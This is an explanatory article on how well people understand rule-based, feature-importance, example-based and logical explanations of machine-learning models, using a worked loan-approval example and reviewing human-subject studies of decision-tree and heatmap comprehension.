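# How well people understand rule, feature-importance, example-based and logical explanations as models and data grow more complex

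## What are rule, feature-importance, exemplar and logical explanations, and how is understanding of them measured?

A machine-learning model takes in a description of a case and returns an output, such as a decision to grant or refuse a loan. Each item in the description is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a film review. The input's data type is its form, usually a table, an image or text. Many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, are black boxes. They compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, and people can't work out the reasons for a decision by reading those numbers. Explainable AI is research that tries to give reasons in a form people can understand.

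Explanations of a model can be rules or decision trees, scores for the features, similar examples, or logical statements of what guarantees the outcome. The comprehensibility of an explanation is how well people can use it to answer questions about the model, which is separate from whether the explanation is true of the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They report that a program can often check an explanation against the model, but tests on people remain the gold standard for whether it helps anyone.

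### One loan model, explained five ways

A lender's model might check whether an applicant has a high enough income, a steady job, and a clean payment record. It approves the loan if at least two of these conditions hold. Four of the eight possible combinations lead to approval.

A decision tree is a flowchart. The reader starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question at each fork and stops at a leaf, which gives the decision. In this example, the first question is whether the applicant has a high income, and the second is whether they have a steady job. Applicants with both are approved, and those with neither are refused. For the rest, the decision depends on their payment record. This tree has six leaves, and no smaller tree reproduces the model.

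The same model can be written as three rules with two conditions each: approve if income and job are good, approve if income and record are good, and approve if job and record are good. It refuses everyone else. An unordered collection of if-then rules like this is called a decision set. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) chose decision sets for the experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* partly because a reader can scan them for the rule that applies.

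A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide a team's gains among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. SHAP scores add up exactly to the output for the case at hand minus a base value, which is the output expected when no feature is known.

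Suppose that in the loan model an unknown condition is equally likely to hold or fail. The base value is then 1/2. Ana meets all three conditions, and we reveal them one at a time, starting with her good income. She then needs at least one of the other two, which has a chance of 3/4, so the first condition adds 1/4. The second makes approval certain and adds another 1/4, and the third adds nothing. Because each condition's contribution depends on the order, the Shapley value averages it over all six orders. Each condition comes first, second and last in two orders each, so its score is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The three scores and the base value add up to 1, which stands for approval.

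In general, write *v(S)* for the average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary freely. With *n* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that only these scores have three properties at once: they sum to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so in practice software approximates it.

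The scores apply to only one applicant. Ben has a high income and a steady job but has missed payments, and the model approves him too. His scores are 1/3 for income, 1/3 for the job and −1/6 for his payment record.

An example-based explanation points to a past case. Ana might hear that the most similar earlier applicant also had a good income, a steady job and a clean record, and got the loan. A prototype is a stored example, or part of one, used for such comparisons. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a model that uses prototypes. A neural network turns each input into a point in an abstract space, and the model gives a new input the class of the nearest prototype, out of 40 per class for film reviews and 20 per class for census records. The explanation consists of that prototype and up to six features that mattered most for the match. Readers have to work out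 the rule from the example themselves. The earlier applicant's case fits a lender who requires two of the three conditions, but it fits equally well a lender who requires all three or one who looks only at income.

Logical explanations do carry a guarantee. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any member is dropped. Any two of Ana's conditions form one. Finding the set with the fewest members overall is computationally harder, as *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) explains. Abductive explanations are also called "PI-explanations" or "sufficient reasons", according to *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021).

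A contrastive explanation, the counterpart of an abductive one, is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the output. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?". Ben's approval has one abductive explanation, income and job together, and two contrastive ones, income alone and job alone, because he would be refused the loan if he stopped meeting either condition. Ana would be refused only if she stopped meeting two conditions.

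Feature-importance scores and logical explanations can differ on which features matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier with three features that uses the second when the first is on and the third when it is off. As a loan policy, it might check the salary of employees and the accounts of the self-employed. An employee with a low salary and excellent accounts is refused whatever the accounts show, so no abductive explanation includes them. Yet the Shapley formula gives the accounts +1/8, compared with −3/8 for the salary and −1/4 for being an employee, because it considers the features in every order, and in some orders the accounts are revealed before the employment status.

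Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values mislead about importance. Their conclusion holds for readers who take a score to mean that this decision depended on this feature. But the score of 1/8 is correct as a measure of how much, on average, learning the feature's value changes the output one expects. The practical concern is that readers may not know which meaning a score has.

### One decision or the whole model

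The tree and the decision set cover every possible applicant, whereas Ana's scores, her predecessor and her abductive explanations concern Ana. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "global" for knowing a model's general patterns and "local" for knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as one rejected loan application. They expect global explanations to matter for science and for detecting bias, and local ones to matter when someone needs a justification for a decision.

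Applying a local explanation to other cases can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who uses Ana's scores for an applicant whose only favorable feature is a high income might add 1/2 + 1/6 and expect approval, but the model rejects the application. Using a global explanation for a single case is safe but can include unnecessary conditions. An applicant with a high income, no steady job and a clean record is approved along a path with all three conditions, although the income and record are enough. Four of the tree's six paths include one unnecessary condition like this. Marques-Silva argues from such results that even supposedly readable models can give explanations with any amount of redundancy, and that logical explanations are as necessary for them as for black boxes.

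It also matters whether the explanation is the model itself. If the lender's software runs the three rules, the rules describe the model exactly. If the software is a neural network, someone has to explain it afterwards, or "post hoc". A common way is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people can read instead. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. Suppose the surrogate for the loan model is a single rule, "approve if income is high". It agrees with the model on six of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 75%. Someone who understands the rule perfectly and uses it to predict the model's decisions will still be wrong on the other two combinations.

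*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a surrogate that approximates the black box only near one input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on them, and fits a linear model to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. It chooses the surrogate by balancing faithfulness near the input against simplicity, measured for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For images and text, LIME caps the number of non-zero weights.

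What LIME scores depends on the type of data. A table has named columns, but a neural network for images works on the colour values of individual pixels, and one for text may work on strings of numbers that stand for words. Scores for these values would mean nothing to a reader, so LIME scores the presence or absence of whole words, or of patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The piece of input that an explanation refers to, whether a column, an image region, a word or a concept, is its interpretable unit. The choice of unit limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

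### Testing whether people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evidence. The most direct comes from experiments in the real application, such as doctors making diagnoses. The cheapest involves no people and uses a proxy, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, which is only as good as earlier evidence that it tracks understanding. The middle level comes from experiments in which people do simplified tasks, and these provide most of what is known about comprehensibility.

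| Test | Sample question about the loan model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Cleo has a low income, a steady job and a clean record. What will the model decide? | Approve |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model approved Ben, who has a high income and a steady job but has missed payments. What would it decide if he lost the job? | Refuse |
| Verification | Dev has a high income, no steady job and a clean record. A colleague reports that the model refused him. Does that agree with the explanation? | No |
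| Rating | How easy was this explanation to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard)? | None |

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts the output after a known change to the input. Results reported as counterfactual simulation don't always come from the same task, because the term has shifted in meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people say what must change in the input to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead had them predict the output for an input already edited, which is easier to run at scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term in the same way. Lage and colleagues had participants judge whether a change to the input would alter the correctness of a recommendation.

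Researchers can record accuracy and response time for each question. For the question about Cleo, accuracy is the share of participants who answer "approve", and response time is the number of seconds between the question appearing and the participant submitting an answer. Response time is useful when nearly everyone answers correctly, because accuracy then can't distinguish explanations that are easy to use from those that take more work. Lage and colleagues recorded both, along with the five-point rating in the table.

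Prior knowledge can distort the results of all these tests. People have their own ideas about who deserves a loan, for example, and can often guess a sensible model's output without looking at the explanation. Lage and colleagues avoided this by writing rules about which foods and medicines suit imaginary aliens. Hase and Bansal kept realistic data, film reviews and census records, but balanced the items in the forward test so that the model was right on half of them. A participant who always gave the true answer would then match the model only half the time.

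A forward test of local explanations must also use inputs other than the explained ones, because the explanation of an input reveals the model's output for it. Ana's scores and base value add up to 1, which means approval, and a LIME explanation comes with the model's predicted probability. A participant could copy the answer from either and score 100% without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and testing.

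Their own procedure has four phases. Participants first study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the same new inputs again. The difference between the two rounds of prediction estimates what the explanations added. The procedure strains memory because participants cannot look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported trouble retaining what they had learned.

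The precaution matters less for a decision tree or a decision set. Cleo's outcome does not appear in the three rules, so participants have to derive it and can keep the rules in view as they answer. They also have to derive the answer in counterfactual simulation, because the question is about an edited input, Ben without his job, while the explanation is about Ben as he is.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the least trustworthy. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?", and found no evidence that the answers predicted performance. Confidence can be just as uninformative. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people did tasks with heatmaps, which are images coloured by how much each region contributed to the model's output. Their mean accuracy was 51.4%,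 but their mean confidence was 73%. On average, they marked about 70% of what they should have marked and about 67% of what they should not have, so the heatmaps barely helped them tell the two apart.

Human tests are expensive, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models in place of human participants. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used them to approximate human simulators and checked how well they agreed with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports experiments with both human participants and language-model judges. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), such simulators can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped. Language models are also a poor guide to how well people can read a long list of rules, which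 is a further reason for caution when studying large explanations.

### Explanation size and working memory

Explanation size is the number of parts a reader must take in, and what counts as a part depends on the type of explanation. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues traces such measures to 51 publications. The table lists the usual measures and their values for the loan model.

| Explanation | Usual measure of size | Loan model |
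|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Leaves, nodes or depth | 6 leaves, depth 3 |
| Decision set | Rules, and conditions per rule | 3 rules, 6 conditions in all |
| Feature attribution | Features with a non-zero score, or a score above some threshold | 3 scores for Ana |
| Examples | Number of examples | 1 past applicant |
| Abductive explanation | Features in the set | 2 conditions for Ana |
| Plain language | Words or sentences | 8 words: "at least two of three conditions must hold" |

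These numbers can be compared within a row but hardly between rows. One past applicant counts as a single example, yet the reader may have to look through a whole file to see what makes that applicant similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in 2017 that a prototype can hold much more information than a feature, and that it is unclear whether people can handle similar numbers of each. This matters little with three conditions, since every explanation in the table fits in a few lines, but with eleven conditions some would no longer fit on a page.

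Psychology gives a reason to expect an explanation's size to matter. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which stores what they are currently thinking about. Lage and colleagues cite this as grounds for expecting some limit on the size of readable explanations, but add that experiments are needed to determine how long an explanation can be. Memory is also only one factor in understanding a printed explanation, because the text stays on the page and the reader has to remember only intermediate results, such as which rules have already failed or which branch of the tree is still open.

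An item in Miller's sense can be a group of facts. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as the names of three American agencies than as nine letters. In an explanation, a cognitive chunk is a group of conditions that a reader treats as one idea, whether or not it has a name. A lender might replace "no missed payments, no defaults and no court judgments" with "clean record", which would shorten the rules for readers who already know the term but give others one more definition to learn. The whole loan model can also become a chunk if a reader notices that its three rules amount to "any two of three", which replaces six conditions with one idea. Neither the tree nor the decision set states the model in that form.

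## Must an explanation grow when the model grows?

People who call a model complex may mean that it has many parameters or layers, that the function it computes is complicated, or that its explanation is long. Any of these can change without the others.

### Large networks with short explanations

A single artificial neuron can implement the three-condition loan model. It counts the conditions an applicant meets and approves if the count is at least two, which takes three weights and a threshold. Suppose we put a hundred layers in front of it, each with three neurons that copy their inputs unchanged. Every layer adds nine weights and three offsets, so the network has 1,204 parameters instead of four. It still makes the same decision about every applicant, and the same three rules explain it.

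Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a similar separation in trained language models. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task, then counted the remaining connections. The parts that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it predicted code better and the parts they had to explain shrank.

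The circuit that handles quotation marks has only nine connections. But Gao and colleagues describe this kind of count as a proxy, and each of the three circuits they studied closely took about one researcher-day to interpret. They also report that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remains a challenge.

The complexity of the function sets a firmer limit on how short an explanation can be than the number of parameters does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures this complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. It proves that any explanation with a shorter program must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would compute the same function and be shorter than the shortest program, which is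 impossible. The hundred copying layers don't raise the limit, because the shortest program is still "count and compare with two".

Rao assumes that a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, represents the mental effort of understanding it. But an explanation doesn't have to be the model's shortest program. Readers usually get rules, trees or scores, and in some of these formats even a simple function can be very long.

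### The loan model with eleven conditions

Suppose the lender now checks eleven conditions and approves anyone who meets at least six. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations, and half of them lead to approval. The model still fits on one line as a weighted sum, with one point per condition and approval at six points or more.

An exact set of approval rules is much longer. Each rule must require at least six conditions to hold, because a rule that required only five would also approve someone who meets those five and nothing else. Now take an applicant who meets exactly six conditions. The rule that approves this applicant can only require conditions from those six, and it must require all of them. So every group of six needs its own rule, and the number of groups is

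$$\binom{11}{6} = \frac{11!}{6!\,5!} = 462.$$

These 462 rules are also enough, because everyone who qualifies meets all six conditions in at least one of them. Together they contain 2,772 conditions. Rules for refusals would be just as many and just as long, because a refusal requires six failed conditions.

An exact decision tree is twice as long. Every path that ends in approval is itself an approval rule, so the tree needs at least 462 approving leaves. By the same argument, it needs at least 462 refusing leaves, for a total of at least 924. A tree that checks the conditions in a fixed order, and stops at the sixth success or the sixth failure, has exactly 924. It is manageable for a single applicant, requiring 9.3 checks on average if all combinations are equally likely. Reading the whole tree to understand the lender's policy would be impractical.

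The function is hardly more complicated, since "six of eleven" has replaced "two of three", but the rule set has grown from 3 rules to 462. Weighted sums aren't always shorter than rules, though. If a lender approves people who meet exactly one of two conditions, the policy takes two short rules and can't be expressed as a weighted sum with a single threshold.

The same problem affects ensembles, models that combine the votes of many trees. Eleven trees that each test one condition and decide by majority vote are equivalent to the eleven-condition loan model and have 22 leaves in total. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns any such ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. For these eleven trees, that single tree would have 924 leaves. Even checking whether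 a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The price of brevity

A surrogate model can be much shorter than an exact tree or rule set if some loss of fidelity is acceptable. Take the six-leaf tree for the original loan model, which approves if at least two of income, job and record are good, and use it as a surrogate for the eleven-condition model. Assume that all 2,048 combinations are equally likely. It's enough to look at the applicants the surrogate approves, because the refusals mirror them. A quarter of these applicants meet all three conditions and need at least three of the other eight, which has a probability of 219/256. The rest meet exactly two and need at least four of the other eight, with a probability of 163/256. The fidelity is therefore

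$$\frac14\cdot\frac{219}{256}+\frac34\cdot\frac{163}{256}=\frac{708}{1024}\approx 69.1\%.$$

That is less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that approves everyone already scores 50%. The table shows the same calculation for trees that decide by majority vote over more conditions.

| Conditions the tree uses | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 69.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 75.0% |
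| 7 | 70 | 80.9% |
| 9 | 252 | 87.7% |
| 11 | 924 | 100% |

Each step at least triples the number of leaves and adds 6 to 12 percentage points. The short trees would probably score higher on real applicants, since people with a high income tend to meet other conditions too. Fidelity depends on the population as well as on the two models.

On real data, keeping an explanation simple can lose much less fidelity to the model. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) trained a tree of depth three to imitate XGBoost, an ensemble method, on census data about who earns more than $50,000. The tree agreed with the ensemble on 92.1% of new cases. The researchers note that a deeper tree would have matched the ensemble more closely but had more complex rules.

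Still, the 7.9% of cases where the surrogate disagrees with XGBoost could account for XGBoost's whole advantage over a simpler model. XGBoost classified 85.1% of people correctly, compared with 80.2% for a tree of depth three trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers and found that surrogates could imitate a network closely and still miss its gains over simpler models. In several cases the surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained on the data. A reader may therefore learn little from a high-fidelity surrogate about why a lender bought the more expensive model.

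### Explaining one decision at a time

An explanation of a single decision can be short and exact because it doesn't have to cover most other cases. Suppose Ana meets seven of the eleven conditions. Any six of those seven guarantee her approval, so one rule with six conditions (an abductive explanation) is enough to explain it. This rule is 462 times shorter than the exact rule set, but it covers only the 2⁵ = 32 combinations in which those six conditions hold, or 1.6% of the total. Cutting the rule to three conditions widens its coverage to 256 combinations, but the lender approves only 219 of them, so the rule is no longer exact.

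LIME makes a similar trade-off by fitting a simple surrogate to altered copies of one input. Researchers often measure its local fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model near that input, by R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a negative score means the surrogate did worse than guessing the average. Limiting the surrogate to a small neighborhood doesn't guarantee a good score, because the model's behavior may be irregular there too.

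One remedy is a more flexible surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use trees with gradual forks, so that a borderline case belongs partly to both branches. They report consistently higher fidelity on several tabular datasets, though the method takes more computation. They argue that people can still follow a path through such a tree, but their three quality measures all assess the explanation itself, not how well people understand it. Such a tree is presumably harder to read than one with yes-or-no questions, and that would need to be tested with people.

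Rao shows that at a fixed level of complexity, the best local explanations have on average no more error than the best global one, since a local explanation can always reuse the global one. Rao also claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's radius. The argument works for neighborhoods so small that a single constant approximates the model well. For larger neighborhoods, Rao divides the neighborhood into many parts but doesn't count the space needed to store a value for each, so the proof doesn't establish that local explanations stay short.

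### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, a program may need a very long time to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model on this basis, calling one type more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions take less computation to answer. In the table, "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No method that fast is known for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

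| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these feature values guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many inputs with these values does the model approve? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

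A program can quickly find the smallest change that would alter the decision of a weighted sum or a tree. For a weighted sum, it ranks the features by how strongly they support the decision and flips them in that order until the decision changes. For a tree, it works up from the leaves and records at each fork the fewest changes that would lead to a different decision. Neural networks have no such fast method, because they can imitate any logical circuit. A fast way to explain every network would also solve problems for which people have failed to find fast solutions for decades.

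These results support the common view that trees and weighted sums are easier to explain than networks, but they don't rank trees against weighted sums. They are also weak evidence about what readers can understand, because "fast" is relative to the size of the model. The 924-leaf tree counts as easy for most of these questions, although no one could take it in. Barceló and colleagues present their measure only as a formal counterpart to a notion that is about people.

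They also asked whether deeper networks are harder to explain. Most of their hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers, so they needed a finer classification of hard problems to compare depths. They proved, for example, that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that the weights have limited precision and that certain complexity classes differ. This result concerns the worst case. A particular deep network can still have a trivial explanation, as the network with a hundred copying layers does.

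A local explanation is shorter than a global one, but Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) showed in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that it can be harder to find. They compared the smallest set of features that determines one decision with the smallest set that determines every decision. In the eleven-condition loan model, these sets contain six and eleven features. The set for one decision is harder to compute for trees and networks, while the reverse is true for weighted sums.

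Rules that people can read may also be hard for a program to explain. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied how hard it is to compute abductive explanations. A program can find one quickly for a decision tree because it can check the leaves one by one. The problem is hard for a decision set, even if every rule is short, because the program has to work out whether the rules together cover every remaining case.

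Combining models also changes which type is easier to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that ensembles of a few trees are easier to explain than ensembles of a few linear models, although a single linear model is easier to explain than a single tree for some questions. The hardness results for networks also extend to current architectures. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that its hardness results hold for any architecture at least as expressive as a simple feed-forward network, including the transformers behind language models.

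### Does a more faithful explanation help the reader?

A longer explanation with higher fidelity is only useful if people can still read it. Let *F* be the fidelity of a surrogate for yes-or-no decisions and *e* the share of cases in which a reader misreads it. If misreadings are unrelated to the surrogate's own errors, the reader predicts the model correctly with probability

$$F(1-e) + (1-F)\,e.$$

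The second term accounts for misreadings, which sometimes cancel an error of the surrogate. With the loan model's figures, someone who misreads the 70-leaf tree in up to 19% of cases does at least as well as someone who reads the six-leaf tree perfectly. For the exact tree, which has 924 leaves, the limit is 31%. How often people misread trees of different depths therefore matters as much as fidelity, and it has to be measured in experiments.

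Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, tested surrogate trees on 57 psychology students at Cardiff University. They told the students that an AI could predict a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements, and asked them to match its performance on the same task. Separate groups saw a tree of depth one, two or three, or no tree. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without. The groups with a tree kept it on the screen for both rounds, then did a last round without it.

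All three groups with trees were clearly more accurate than the group without, but their accuracy was very similar at every depth. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest, and gave the highest ratings for understanding and trust. Those ratings are the only evidence that deeper trees improved understanding, though the study is sometimes summarized as showing that more detailed surrogates do so. Accuracy fell when the trees disappeared, so part of the students' success had come from looking up the answer.

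Zhang and colleagues attribute the equal accuracy to a ceiling effect. The students were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, so the result doesn't prove that the extra depth was useless. A single question probably separated most of the wines, so deeper trees would have added little fidelity. For a task like that, the shortest tree is the better choice because students perform equally well with it in a third of the time. However, students with trees of depth one or two generally trusted the AI less than students with no tree.

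In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the size of the explanation constant and instead varied how correct it was. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to spot, so a heatmap highlighted it. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Each participant had 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without.

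| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance is 50%) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% than at 85% or 100%, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 percentage points and a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A heatmap may stop being useful below some threshold between 70% and 100%, but the data don't show where that threshold is.

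Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the curves right, and many of the others stayed near chance. They still had to work out what to look for in the highlighted areas. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were again a poor guide to their performance. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole barely beat chance.

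In this experiment, a heatmap with 85% correctness is slightly off every time, which a reader may be able to tolerate. This differs from fidelity in surrogate trees, where 85% means the tree gives the right output for 85% of inputs and the wrong one for the rest. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it's unclear whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help, and the curves were artificial.

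The two experiments suggest different risks in choosing between a short explanation and a faithful one. The Cardiff students took longer when given extra detail and were not measurably more accurate. Baer and colleagues found that a large loss of correctness can remove most of an explanation's value even when it is no harder to read. Measuring the trade-off between size and correctness would require varying each separately in the same experiment, which neither team did.

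## How deep can a decision tree be before people misread it?

How much of a tree people have to read depends on what they want to know. In the 924-leaf tree for the eleven-condition loan model, classifying one applicant requires answering at most 11 questions. But if the tree splits on income first, someone who wants to know every way the lender can refuse a person with a high income has to find 210 refusal leaves.

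To classify one case, a reader follows a single path through the tree, but a question about the whole model can require reading every fork. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) gives the maximum number of forks for trees with two branches per fork. At a depth of *d*, a path has at most *d* forks, but the whole tree can have 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1. At a depth of six, a path has at most six forks and the whole tree has up to 63.

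On a single path, errors should build up gradually, with no depth at which reading suddenly fails. If a reader misreads each fork with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of following a path of *d* forks without a mistake is (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, this is 95% for five forks, 90% for ten and 74% for thirty. The error rate per fork would then matter as much as the number of forks.

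### Sorting animals with up to eleven leaves

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) systematically varied the structure of trees, using 3 to 11 leaves, two to four branches per fork and a depth of at most seven. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and reptiles. Their 69 respondents were data-mining experts, other computer scientists and students, and 17 of them did only the first task.

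*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, the report on the pilot study by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, shows the trees. The one with seven leaves first tests whether the animal gives milk, which identifies mammals. It then tests for feathers, which identify birds, then fins, which identify fish, and then a backbone. Animals with a backbone are amphibians if they are aquatic and reptiles if they aren't. Those without one are insects if they fly and molluscs if they don't. So a reader must follow one test to recognize a mammal but five to recognize a reptile. Piltaver and colleagues call this number the question depth, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a question.

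Four tasks measured performance. The other 19 questions asked for opinions about the trees.

| Task | What the reader does | Questions | People | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features must change, must stay the same or are irrelevant for the animal to get another class | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
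| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The classify task is forward simulation, and the explain task is counterfactual simulation in its original sense. In one explain question, participants must say how a fish would have to differ for the tree to classify it as an amphibian. In the seven-leaf tree, it must have no fins, while the answers on milk, feathers, backbone and living in water must stay the same. Participants therefore have to get five entries right instead of one, which probably explains some of the lower accuracy.

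The discover task used trees that show how many members of a class reach each node. The reader might have to notice, for example, that most birds end up in one leaf but a few end up in another because they can't fly. In the pilot, 18 people answered 62.5% of these questions correctly. Some of them rated the questions easy but got almost all of them wrong, so they had evidently misunderstood the task. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 72.8% to the size of the trees.

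Experience with trees made little difference on the easy tasks but a large one on the hard tasks. Experts classified 99% of animals correctly, and students roughly 97%. Experts scored 96% on the explain task and 89% on the discover task, while students scored 83% and 64%. The two groups did equally well at validating statements. Results from experts may therefore be a poor guide to how well other people would answer questions about a whole tree.

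### What slowed readers down

Question depth had the strongest effect of all the structural properties. Piltaver and colleagues compared classification questions that differed by one step in depth, on trees with the same number of leaves and branches per fork. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. In the explain task, deeper questions also required more menu selections, so respondents spent some of the extra time clicking. Each selection took about 1 to 2.5 seconds in the pilot.

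Accuracy in the classify task did not fall with question depth. It fell in the other three tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount. The classify data contain only about 50 wrong answers out of 2,070, too few to show a slow build-up of errors. The data do rule out a steep rise in misreading among computer scientists and students on paths of up to seven forks.

The number of leaves mattered less than question depth when people worked on a single case. More leaves made people slower at classifying and explaining, but only when the question wasn't trivial. For example, identifying a mammal takes one answer, however large the rest of the tree is. The effect of leaf count was closer to that of question depth in the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look at more of the tree. Negated statements in questions slowed people down and reduced their accuracy more than any of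 the structural changes did.

The number of leaves best predicted how difficult respondents found a whole tree. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues also showed respondents two trees that each had nine leaves and three branches per fork, but one was two levels deep and the other four. The average preference was 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3, which is practically none. Limiting depth alone is thus a crude way to keep a tree readable, because it caps the longest path, while people judging the whole tree respond mainly to the number of leaves.

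Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of where the leaves are:

$$c_1=\sum_{l} w_l\,d_l \qquad\qquad c_2=\sum_{l} w_l \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{path}(l)} b_i$$

Here *d<sub>l</sub>* is the depth of leaf *l*, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the number of branches at fork *i* on the path to that leaf, and *w<sub>l</sub>* is a weight. With all weights set to 1, *c*<sub>1</sub> is 26 for the seven-leaf animal tree and 16 for the six-leaf loan tree. In trees with two branches per fork, *c*<sub>2</sub> is twice *c*<sub>1</sub>.

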